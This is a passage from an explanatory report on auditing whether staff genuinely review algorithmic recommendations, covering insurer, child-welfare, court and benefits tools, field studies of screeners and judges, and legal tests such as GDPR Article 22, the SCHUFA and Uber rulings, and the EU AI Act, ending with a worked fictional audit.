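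STAT's reporters Ross and Herman found the 16.6-day prediction in a real patient's records. A NaviHealth medical director had cited it two days before the company denied payment, when arguing that the patient had recovered enough to no longer qualify. The records show that the prediction was part of the argument, but not that the director would have decided otherwise without it. A class action alleges that UnitedHealth used the program to deny claims systematically. UnitedHealth denies using the program for coverage decisions and says the suit has no merit, according to Healthcare Dive.

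An auditor with the company's logs could test whether the prediction has become binding by subtracting the predicted number of days from the number covered for each patient. Patients recover at different speeds, so the differences should be widely spread if coverage follows recovery. If many stays end on the predicted day, coverage probably follows the prediction. If the spread shrank in 2023 although the patients were no different from those in 2022, the narrower target is the likely cause. The audit file should therefore include performance targets and managers' instructions as well as the log.

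### Open screens, stock reasons and timed staff

A log can show that a document was on the screen, but not that anyone considered it. It is more informative when the auditor knows which advice was wrong and which document showed the error. Suppose staff followed wrong advice in 40 cases. In 30 they never opened the document, and in 10 they opened it and followed the advice anyway. Staff in the 30 cases may have lacked time, and if so, more reading time would help. It might not help in the other 10, where staff may have skimmed the page, or seen the problem but feared being blamed for departing from the advice.

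A written reason doesn't always show that the reviewer considered the case. In a 2024 ProPublica article, Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged that some colleagues kept up the pace by pasting in denial wording that a nurse had prepared. She and another former director said that people at Cigna called this "click and close." Day also recalled doctors telling her in early 2022 that they couldn't do a good job in the four minutes that the company's dashboards listed for a prior authorization, the approval an insurer requires before an expensive treatment.

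To check whether written reasons are specific, the auditor can show a reader one reason and four files from similar cases with the same outcome, one of which it was written for, and ask the reader to pick that file. Guessing would match about 10 of 40 reasons, so if readers match only 12, the reasons contain almost nothing about the individual cases. Even when a reason is specific, the person may have come up with it after deciding.

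Staff who know they are being timed will change how long they take. Day alleges that speed counted towards raises and bonuses, while Cigna says its scores did not track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Where speed does affect pay, the length of a four-minute review may depend more on the target than on the case.

A minimum review time creates the opposite problem, because staff can leave a file open until the time has passed. If an office requires three minutes and 40% of reviews end within ten seconds of that mark, the logged times reflect compliance with the rule. Timestamps from before the office announced any time rule are more trustworthy, if the software was already storing them for another purpose.

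## What fieldwork shows

A log can show when a screener opened a family's file and when she recommended an investigation, but not how she reached that decision. To find that out, an auditor has to watch people at work and interview them. Researchers who did this found that some people decide first and cite the score afterwards, so their agreement with it doesn't show that it influenced them. Others change the answers they enter until the tool recommends what they want, so the override rate can be low even when people often depart from the tool's original advice.

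### Deciding before the score appears

Allegheny County hired the consultants Hornby Zeller Associates to follow the introduction of its hotline tool. Their report, *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), draws partly on interviews with 23 managers, supervisors and call screeners just before the launch, and on two surveys of the county's 21 screeners afterwards. In the first survey, over 40% of the 16 who replied said they consistently used the tool to inform their recommendation, and 31% said they rarely or never did. In the second, which 18 screeners answered, three of those who did not use the tool said they had formed their recommendation before running the score.

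Only three screeners reported this, but they volunteered it in an open comment, so others may have worked the same way without mentioning it. When these three agreed with the tool, the score had not influenced them. It may also not have influenced some of the screeners who told the consultants they liked the score because it helped to validate their decision.

According to the survey, screeners also rate the risk to a child and the child's safety before they see the score, and one of them asked the county to stop locking these ratings once the score appears. The ratings give an auditor a record of the screener's judgment before the advice. If screeners often rate a call as low-risk but recommend an investigation after seeing a high score, the score is probably changing their minds. This evidence is indirect, because a screener who rates the risk as low may have another reason to recommend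 an investigation.

Staff may also have noticed signs of the database fault that gave many families the wrong score. In spring 2017, 13 of the 18 screeners said scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and two said this happened more often. Nine said they told a supervisor when it did. The screeners may instead have disagreed with the model, since one complained that it ignored services already helping a family. But if the county had recalculated a few of the scores they doubted, it might have found the fault almost two years sooner.

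### Judges who never looked

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) studied a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. It scores defendants from 0 to 18 on their risk of reconviction within three years of leaving prison. Judges see only a label, which is "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" advises the judge to order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background, which the state hoped would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison.

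Pruss reports interviewing 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission, which adds up to 22, though she gives the total as 23. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several judges asked her to show them where the label was on the sentencing form. One could not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

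Some judges ordered a report in every trial case, and others almost never did. A judge who always orders a report would agree with 100% of the tool's "Additional Information" labels, and one who never does would agree with 0%, even though neither reads the labels or is influenced by the tool.

The commission's own analysis found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports, which supports what the judges told Pruss and is strong evidence that the tool did not bind them. But the analysis could not show whether judges had read the advice and rejected it or had never seen it. The commission would need to improve the advice if judges had rejected it, and the form or the training if they had never seen it. Pruss found reasons to do both, since many judges did not know how the tool worked and none wanted to change how they ordered reports. Some also had good reasons to reject the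 advice, because a report can take 60 days or more and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail.

Overriding a tool and ignoring it can look the same in the records. Pruss cites a study of the Allegheny hotline by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), who found that screeners reduced the algorithm's disparity between Black and white children by assessing cases as a whole and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations. By contrast, most of Pennsylvania's judges had not looked at their tool's advice.

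### Scores as justification

Judges can also use a score to justify a decision they have already made. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, a sociologist interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large counties, and spent 50 hours observing one county's bond court. Most of the hearings there opened with a stock statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. Judges cited the score when it suited them, and otherwise routinely said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason of their own.

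One judge admitted that he sometimes used the score to justify a decision the victim opposed, such as setting bond for someone the victim wanted locked up. The researcher concludes that scores mainly lend legitimacy to harsh decisions, but in this example the score supported a lenient one. The interviews are better evidence that judges cite scores selectively than that they cite them mainly to justify harsh decisions.

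Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without regard to the algorithm's score, and 70 of her decisions happen to match it. She cites the score in 60 of those 70 cases. An auditor who relies on the reasons in the transcripts will conclude that the tool guided 60 decisions, though it guided none. Comparing her decisions with and without a score would correct the estimate.

Judges' interview statements can be more reliable when they match what the judges do. One judge told the researcher that scores understate the danger from defendants with high-capacity ammunition magazines, because the tool doesn't consider weapons. Months later, the researcher watched her interrupt a defence lawyer who was relying on a low score, and detain a defendant whose case involved such a magazine. She departed from the advice because of a fact the tool doesn't consider, although she may have known she was being observed.

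Another judge said he normally looks for the reasons behind a high score and checks whether he agrees. But when he has had no time to prepare, he opens the file at the page with the score. An auditor could look for deference by finding his most crowded days in the court's calendar and checking whether he follows the tool more often on them, especially in cases whose facts contradict it.

### Comparing what judges report with how they sentence

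In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges about the sentencing tool that Stevenson and Doleac also studied, and 85 replied. About half said they always or almost always considered its result when sentencing drug and property offenders, and about a third said they usually did. Yet records for 2016 show that judges gave an alternative sentence to only 42% of the people the tool classed as low-risk and 23% of those it classed as higher-risk. The rate for low-risk people ranged from 7% to 85% depending on the judge.

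The judges may still have answered truthfully, since a judge can consider a recommendation and reject it. Some of the overrides probably reflect a lack of treatment places rather than disagreement with the tool. Seven in ten of the judges rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate. Garrett and Monahan, using data on treatment resources, also found that judges imposed more alternative sentences where more treatment was available, though those districts may differ in other ways too.

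The survey was anonymous, which may have encouraged frankness. One judge who paid little attention to the tool's worksheets added, "I also don't go to psychics." But anonymity prevented the researchers from comparing individual judges' answers with the sentences they imposed. An auditor could put a code on each questionnaire and have an outside party match it to the judge's record, so that nobody in the agency learns who said what.

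Six in ten judges thought that having to write a reason for denying a low-risk offender an alternative sentence would increase the use of alternatives. Two-thirds opposed such a rule, and several objected to the extra paperwork. Many judges therefore expected the burden of explaining a departure to change sentences, even though it would give them no new information about the offender.

### Changing the answers

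Judges usually see recommendations that other people have prepared. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the pretrial officers who do this work. She began with 26 interviews across 11 states, then focused on Virginia, where all pretrial agencies use the same tool. There she interviewed another 48 people, mostly pretrial officers and supervisors, and visited eight jurisdictions to shadow officers and attend bail hearings. The tool combines facts such as employment and past drug abuse into a risk level, and a grid converts that level and the charge into a recommendation to release or detain.

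Officers use some judgment in recording facts. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked at least 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. A defendant who works 25 hours could get a different score, and perhaps a different recommendation, depending on who interviews him.

When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer deliberately changed the entries for employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes kept the more favourable answer if it seemed legitimate.

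Officers may also override a recommendation openly by giving the court a written justification, but state guidelines tell them not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that officers could get around this limit by describing the defendant's circumstances to the court without recording an override. The files therefore do not record several kinds of departure from the recommendations.

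| What the officer does | What the file shows | Where an auditor can look |
|---|---|---|
| Records an override and justifies it | Override | Override count |
| Accepts the recommendation but writes a note arguing against it | Agreement | Text of the notes |
| Changes an answer until the recommendation changes | Agreement | Earlier versions of the answers |
| Doesn't interview the defendant | No score or recommendation | Missing interviews by officer and shift |

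Suppose an agency handles 1,000 defendants. Officers record 100 overrides, write notes against the recommendation in another 70 cases, and change answers to reverse it in 30 more. The official override rate is 10%, but officers departed from the tool's original advice in 20% of cases.

If the software keeps only the final answers, the auditor can look for adjustments in cases where a single answer decides the recommendation. Suppose being employed would change the recommendation from detention to release for 200 of the 1,000 defendants. If officers recorded 75% of these 200 as employed, but only 60% of similar defendants whose recommendation didn't depend on the answer, they probably changed about 30 answers. Riley reports that many pretrial workers acknowledged influencing the tool's inputs or outputs, and a calculation like this can show how often they did it, which interviews can't.

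Some officers go to the other extreme. One told Riley that nobody should override the assessment, because the tool gives the best results when officers use it as designed. An officer who follows this rule in every case is deferring to the tool, which an override rate of zero could not show on its own.

### The cost of departing from the advice

Interviews can also show what people expect to happen if they override the tool. State officials questioned one Virginia officer about his frequent overrides. He was never penalised, but he understood that they reviewed his compliance rate from time to time. If an auditor found that he overrode the tool less often afterwards, this scrutiny would be a likely explanation, unrelated to the tool's accuracy.

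Fear of blame can also lead officers to depart from the tool's recommendation. Some told Riley that they recommended detention for people charged with rape, murder or child sexual abuse even when the tool recommended release. One explained that if the judge then released the defendant and he committed another crime, nobody could blame the pretrial office. At another agency, prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for the recommendations. The agency then added a disclaimer to its reports stating that the software generates the recommendations and that they don't reflect staff's opinions.

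Fear of blame might also explain why pretrial officers in the southeastern county recommended detention so often, but only interviews in that county could confirm it.

### People who shape the case earlier

In Virginia, pretrial officers depend on jail staff to arrange interviews with defendants. Some officers suspected that jail staff avoided this work by falsely reporting that defendants had declined. A defendant who misses the interview reaches court without a score, and the judge may take the missing score as a sign that he refused to cooperate. The tool has never advised on his case, so he isn't included in the override rate. If one shift reports that 60% of defendants declined and the others report 15%, the auditor should ask the defendants what the staff told them.

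Lawyers can also settle a case before the judge considers the tool's advice. In Garrett and Monahan's data, over a thousand offenders eligible for the sentencing tool had no completed form on record. Written plea agreements were more common in these cases (62%) than in those with a form (39%). Garrett and Monahan point out that prosecutors and defence lawyers may still have used the tool in their negotiations. If so, the tool could influence a sentence without the judge seeing its result.

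In 2014, Polish job centres introduced a profiling tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined the help they could apply for. The groups held 2%, 65% and 33% of the unemployed, according to an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. The rules made it difficult to change someone's profile, and unemployed people tried to game the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the tool excluded many people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

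Under such rules, a clerk who leaves a profile unchanged may still think it is wrong. If clerks and claimants can't easily change the result, they have more reason to adjust the answers that produce it. An auditor should therefore watch the interviews where those answers are collected, and ask clerks why they left a profile unchanged.

### How to carry out the fieldwork

The auditor should first follow several cases from the first entry to the final signature and shadow everyone who handles them. In a Virginia court, that would include the jail officer who arranges the interview, the pretrial officer, the lawyers and the judge. Riley's approach is a good model where many offices use the tool. She interviewed people in many places to learn how the process varied, then visited offices that shared the same tool and rules, so that differences between them had to come from something else.

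People who volunteer for interviews may not be typical. Pruss invited 86 judges and interviewed 15, and some who declined said it was because they lacked knowledge of the tool. An agency can instead use its override records to select people who override often, seldom and at an average rate, and make sure that new staff and night shifts are represented. A small office can interview everyone.

Fifteen interviews can easily miss an uncommon practice. If 10% of a large staff adjust answers, the chance that 15 randomly chosen people include none of them is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. It takes 29 interviews to bring this below 5%, and interviewees who adjust answers must also be willing to admit it. The auditor should promise not to report individuals, because adjusting answers may break the rules.

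Pruss's interview guide opens with brief questions about the judge's career, then asks how the judge normally decides a sentence, using a case from the past week, and only then turns to the tool. This order makes judges less likely to mention the tool just because they think the interviewer wants to hear about it. The guide then asks for a case in which the tool changed the sentence and one in which it had no effect. Asking about colleagues also helps. Nine of Pruss's judges volunteered that judges don't like others telling them what to do, but none thought this applied to them.

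While shadowing, the auditor can note whether each person reaches a decision before the score appears. Suppose that in 45 of 60 calls, a screener says what she would do before she sees the score. The score points to a different decision in nine of those calls, and she changes her mind in three. This gives a reliance probability of 3 ÷ 9 = 33%, but with so few cases the true figure could be from about 7% to 70%.

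Asking people to reason aloud about past cases produces useful examples more quickly. The auditor picks perhaps eight closed cases that a colleague decided, including some in which the file contradicts the advice, and hides the score and the outcome. The person reads each file and says what matters and why. After they decide, the auditor shows them the score and asks them to keep reasoning aloud. A person who now reinterprets the same facts to fit the score may do the same at work. One who explains why the score is wrong can at least recognise the error, though thinking aloud probably makes people more careful than usual.

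### Checking fieldwork against the records

Interviewees may not be typical of the staff, so the auditor should compare their override rates, experience and caseloads with everyone else's. Records can also show whether a practice that a few people describe is widespread. If two screeners say they decide before looking at the score, the log can show how often other screeners enter a recommendation before opening the score.

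People may overstate their independence, especially if their professional pride depends on it. Seven of Pruss's 15 judges described their own sentencing as better than that of other judges. A screener who says she always reads the family's records before accepting the advice may believe it, even if the log shows she opened them in only 12 of her last 50 cases. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker, such as having changed answers to get a different recommendation, are more credible because people have little reason to invent them.

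The auditor should also consider who is asking the questions. Allegheny's screeners were answering consultants their employer had hired. Pruss discloses that she contributes to campaigns against this kind of technology, which could affect both her questions and the answers she got. The commission's figures are therefore a valuable check on her main finding, because the commission had developed the tool and had no incentive to show that judges ignored it.

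Staff who know someone is watching may read more carefully or override more often. To check for this, the auditor can compare each person's log from the visit with their log from earlier months. If a screener usually overrides 3% of recommendations and spends four minutes on a call, but overrides 9% and spends seven minutes while the auditor is there, the visit shows how she works under observation. Longer visits may help, because people tend to return to their habits as they get used to the observer, and the auditor can use the log to check whether she has returned to hers.

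## What courts and regulators ask for

Evidence about how people use a tool can also decide a legal case. Data-protection laws in the EU, the UK and California put special duties on organisations that make automated decisions, and an organisation can usually avoid those duties by having a person decide. Courts and regulators therefore have to decide when the person contributes so little that the decision still counts as automated.

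### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

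An organisation could try to avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee sign them. According to the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the EU guidelines on Article 22 rule this out. Human intervention must be more than symbolic, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Written rules can show authority and training records can show competence, but evidence from real cases is needed to show that the intervention is more than symbolic, such as logs of the files staff opened and examples of recommendations they rejected.

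The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

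The court rejected this argument, which is the usual defence of an advisory tool. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the score would count as mere preparation and fall outside Article 22. The applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

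The court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases." Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this factual finding. A court might reach a different conclusion about a lender that often grants loans to people with low scores.

The finding is in effect an agreement rate for low scores alone, so it has the weaknesses of any agreement rate. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but its staff would have refused 900 of them anyway because of their income and debts. The score changed 70 decisions. A second bank refuses 600 of its 1,000 low scorers but would have refused 200 without the score, so the score changed 400 decisions. The first bank fits the court's description better, though the score has far more influence at the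 second. A bank that wants to show that it doesn't draw strongly on a score should therefore count refusals and measure the score's influence, either by hiding the score from staff in a random share of cases or by looking for a jump in the refusal rate at its cut-off score.

The judgment doesn't distinguish between loan officers who defer to a score and those who agree with it for good reason. Even if officers read every file and find the score nearly always right, it may still play what the court calls a "determining role." This makes sense for a law that protects applicants, who need an explanation of the score in either case.

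### The Uber drivers

Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether people who reviewed an algorithm's output had really taken part in the decision. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software detected possible fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

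A lower court accepted this argument about human review in 2021. The appeal court overturned that part of the decision in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act." Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, quotes this phrase from the judgment.

Several facts counted against Uber. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the risk team worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers. The court had no examples or figures of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati report that the messages to three of the drivers did not specify what they had done wrong, and that Uber did not explain how the reviewers had influenced the decisions.

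The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had intervened. The interview is better evidence than a signature because it could have brought out facts that the software lacked, but an interviewer can still follow the software whatever the driver says.

Uber could have made a stronger case with records of what its reviewers opened and how many flagged accounts they cleared. Reviews that cleared 200 of every 1,000 flagged accounts could hardly have been symbolic. If the reviewers had cleared none, Uber would have needed people who hadn't seen the flags to grade a sample of files to show that the software had been right.

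WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that Uber required two employees to agree. The strength of this safeguard depends on how attentive each employee is. If each reviewer spots 10% of mistaken flags and they work independently, at least one of them will spot 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and follows it, the figure stays close to 10%.

A later case against Uber depended on whether anyone had been involved in its decisions about drivers. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated in the case. The Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud or deactivated drivers with low ratings.

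Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber says it will appeal and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is few enough for an auditor to check every case. A log of which employee closed each account, and what that employee opened before doing so, would do much to settle the dispute.

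### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A, in force since February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person.

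The Act also made solely automated decisions easier to justify, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A token human review is therefore less likely than before to make the decision itself unlawful, but an organisation that mistakes it for a real review will probably fail to provide these safeguards.

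The extent of profiling concerns how much the score influences decisions, so comparing decisions made with and without it provides relevant evidence. Judging whether human involvement is "meaningful" requires evidence about the reviewer. In its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects reviewers to check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, weigh it against other information, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

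Given that warning, an organisation with a high agreement rate should produce better evidence, such as review times on difficult cases or a graded sample of accepted recommendations. The evidence also has to cover each part of the score range, because the ICO found recruiters who reviewed high-scoring applicants and hardly looked at low-scoring ones. Ministers can make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, so the test may become more specific.

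### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency has written the most concrete test. Its rules, in force since January 2026, cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who

- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
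- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business must meet all three conditions to stay outside the rules. Otherwise, when it makes significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care, it must give people notice, access to information about the decision and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 2027 to comply. The rules don't bind public agencies, so they wouldn't apply to a county hotline or a court.

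For the first condition, a business could give staff sample outputs and ask what they mean. Many of the Pennsylvania judges in Pruss's study did not know how their tool worked and would have struggled to answer. For the second, the business can check the log, because a reviewer who opened only the score has not analysed any other information. For the third, a written policy helps, but the business should also check whether supervisors reverse overrides and whether overriding makes it harder for staff to meet their targets.

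An earlier draft of the rules would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, a standard closer to the "draws strongly" test in the SCHUFA case. The final rules don't cover a decision in which a manager relies heavily on a score, as long as she also reviews the other information and is free to decide differently.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how AI tools are designed and used, whoever makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and agencies use for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption doesn't cover most risk scores.

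Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Unusually for a law, the article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

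A provider can support its claim to have met Article 14 with interface tests, such as checks that trained users can find the override button and interpret a score of 70 correctly. An agency can produce training certificates and job descriptions. None of this evidence shows whether staff depart from wrong advice. Staff can be aware of automation bias and still have it. A seeded-error test would be much better evidence that oversight is effective, though the Act doesn't explicitly require one.

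Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that providers and users can trace how the systems work and identify risks. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The general rule covers events in the system and doesn't explicitly require the log to show which files the reviewer opened or what she thought before seeing the advice. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These include the identity of the people who verified a match.

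Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an audit. The Allegheny database fault went unnoticed for about two and a half years. If the county had deleted its logs after six months, researchers would have lost most of the wrong scores that let them test how staff responded.

The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU rule on whether a person really took part in a hiring, credit or similar decision.

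### Oversight that has to improve decisions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has proposed a more demanding definition of meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system." The document explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so an organisation that falls short of the definition hasn't necessarily broken the law.

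To meet this definition, an agency has to compare its final decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In the earlier example, Office A would pass and Office B would fail, because Office B made more errors than it would have by accepting every recommendation. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would also fail, because they did worse than the tool.

The definition can be unfair to careful reviewers of a very good tool. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer handles 500 a year, she may go a year without a chance to improve a decision. An agency could give her closed cases with altered advice to test whether she would catch an error. The agency may also be unable to tell whether oversight improved anything if outcome data are missing.

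The EDPS also recommends a presumption of automation where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it operated on its own and put effective oversight in place, for example by designing the screen to encourage critical thinking. An agency could apply this presumption once its override rate fell below a set level, without waiting for proof that staff had stopped using their own judgement.

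### Process tests and Green's objection

Most of these tests concern the reviewer's position and working method. Few require anyone to measure what happens to decisions.

| Test | Authority and competence | Considering the case | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Required | Must be more than symbolic | Not measured |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | How strongly the decision-maker draws on the score |
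| UK, Article 22A and ICO guidance | Required by the guidance | Required by the guidance | Extent of profiling |
| California | Required | Required | Not measured |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | System must make it possible | Not measured |
| EDPS definition | Expected | Active involvement | Must improve decisions |

None of them requires measuring responsiveness. Suppose trained reviewers at a California company handle 100 cases. They open all the relevant documents, spend ten minutes on each case, and have full authority to disagree with the tool. The tool is wrong in 20 of the cases, and they follow it in all 20. Their logs would show careful review, and the company would have a good argument that it met all three conditions.

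Lawmakers have reasons to prefer tests of process. A court can check whether a reviewer opened a file even if the court doesn't know the right answer to the case, and a small firm can't collect enough wrong recommendations to measure responsiveness precisely. Process tests also catch the crudest failures, such as denials that nobody read.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of tool, criminal risk assessments and the Allegheny hotline tool. He argues that they all assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the vast majority of research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

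In his view, this makes the rules harmful as well as ineffective. Requiring human oversight lets an agency adopt a flawed tool on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes, which makes the tool look legitimate without making anyone safer. When the person misses a mistake, the vendor and the agency can blame that low-level employee.

The European Commission's study of recruiters and bankers supports his concern. The evidence from Allegheny is more favourable to oversight, at least for scores that were too low, but it wasn't available when the county introduced the tool.

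One reply to Green is that a law could require agencies to test oversight before relying on it. An agency might have to show that staff reject at least half of the wrong recommendations planted in closed cases and override no more than 5% of the sound ones. If staff rejected 30 of 50 planted errors, the agency could be fairly confident that they respond to errors, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. If they rejected three, the agency could no longer present the reviewer as a safeguard. Green himself demands something similar, a written justification of why an algorithm is suitable, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works.

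Such a standard addresses only part of Green's objection. A tool can violate people's rights even if staff catch most of its errors, and Green argues that governments shouldn't use such a tool, with or without oversight. A pass mark could also make it easier to blame the reviewer who misses an error in a real case. He would therefore require agencies to publish their justification and bar them from using the algorithm until it has received public review and approval.

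## Planning an audit and working one through

Counting overrides takes days, while planting errors and interviewing people take months, so it makes sense for an agency testing its own staff to start with the quickest evidence and stop once the answer is clear. The audit below follows that order. The office is fictional, and its figures are invented except where they come from a named study.

A benefits agency uses a tool that recommends awarding or refusing hardship payments. The agency's 40 caseworkers receive 20,000 recommendations a year and override 400 of them, or 2%. The director asks whether the caseworkers still decide anything. To make this measurable, the auditor asks how often caseworkers override a recommendation when the claimant's file shows that it is wrong.

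### Fixing the rules first

An auditor who has already seen the results can easily choose a sample or pass mark that suits them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which proposes a way to audit content moderation, therefore sets out the sample, the variables and the decision rules before anyone examines the records. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK regulator (ICO) also expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size and acceptable error rates.

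The auditor in this example writes down one rule for the verdict, based on the 95% confidence interval for the share of clear errors that caseworkers catch. The advice counts as binding if the whole interval lies below half, and as not binding in clear cases if the whole interval lies above half. Otherwise the verdict is undecided. The threshold of half is a judgment, and an agency that presents its staff as a safeguard might well demand a higher one.

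The plan also lists the innocent explanation that each step could rule out.

| Step | Staff time | Innocent explanation it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 80 hours | The tool is hardly ever wrong |
| Thresholds and past model changes | 100 hours | Caseworkers would decide the same way without the tool |
| Seeded errors | 250 hours | Caseworkers accept wrong advice only when the file is open to interpretation |
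| Fieldwork | 300 hours | Caseworkers could not have recognised the errors on their own |

### Existing records

In 2,000 of the 20,000 cases the law left no choice, for example because the claimant lived outside the area. Caseworkers overrode 400 of the remaining 18,000 recommendations (2.2%). They overrode 340 of 12,000 recommendations to award a payment (2.8%) and 60 of 6,000 recommendations to refuse one (1%). A wrong refusal can leave a family without money for food, so the auditor concentrates on refusals.

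Twelve caseworkers made no overrides in about 450 cases each. If an event has a true rate r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when r = 3 ÷ n. The 95% upper bound on each caseworker's true override rate is therefore about 3 ÷ 450, or 0.7%. Drug researchers use the same 3 ÷ n rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. An auditor similarly needs to ask whether the twelve caseworkers had anything to override, because the bound doesn't show this.

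Two experienced reviewers read a random 200 of the 5,940 refusals that caseworkers accepted, without seeing the tool's advice. They agreed that the claimant was entitled to a payment in 6 cases and disagreed in another 4. Six in 200 is 3%, or about 180 wrong refusals a year. The reviewers also found that 45 of the 60 overrides were justified. Caseworkers therefore overrode about 45 ÷ (45 + 180) = 20% of the tool's wrong refusals. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from 11% to 41%.

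The tool is clearly wrong often enough that caseworkers have errors to catch. But according to the log, they opened the claimant's documents in 93% of the refusals they accepted and spent a median of five minutes on the file, so they don't seem to be approving refusals without reading. They may have judged these files differently from the reviewers, who disagreed with each other on 4 of the 10 files in which at least one of them thought the claimant was entitled.

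### A threshold that moved

The tool gives each claim a score from 0 to 100, and caseworkers see only the recommendation. Until last January it recommended refusal for scores of 65 or more. The agency then lowered the threshold to 60, so the recommendation for claims scoring 60 to 64 changed from "award" to "refuse" on the same facts.

| Score | Refused in the year before | Refused in the year after |
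|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59 | 5% of 800 | 5% of 800 |
| 60 to 64 | 6% of 600 | 97% of 600 |

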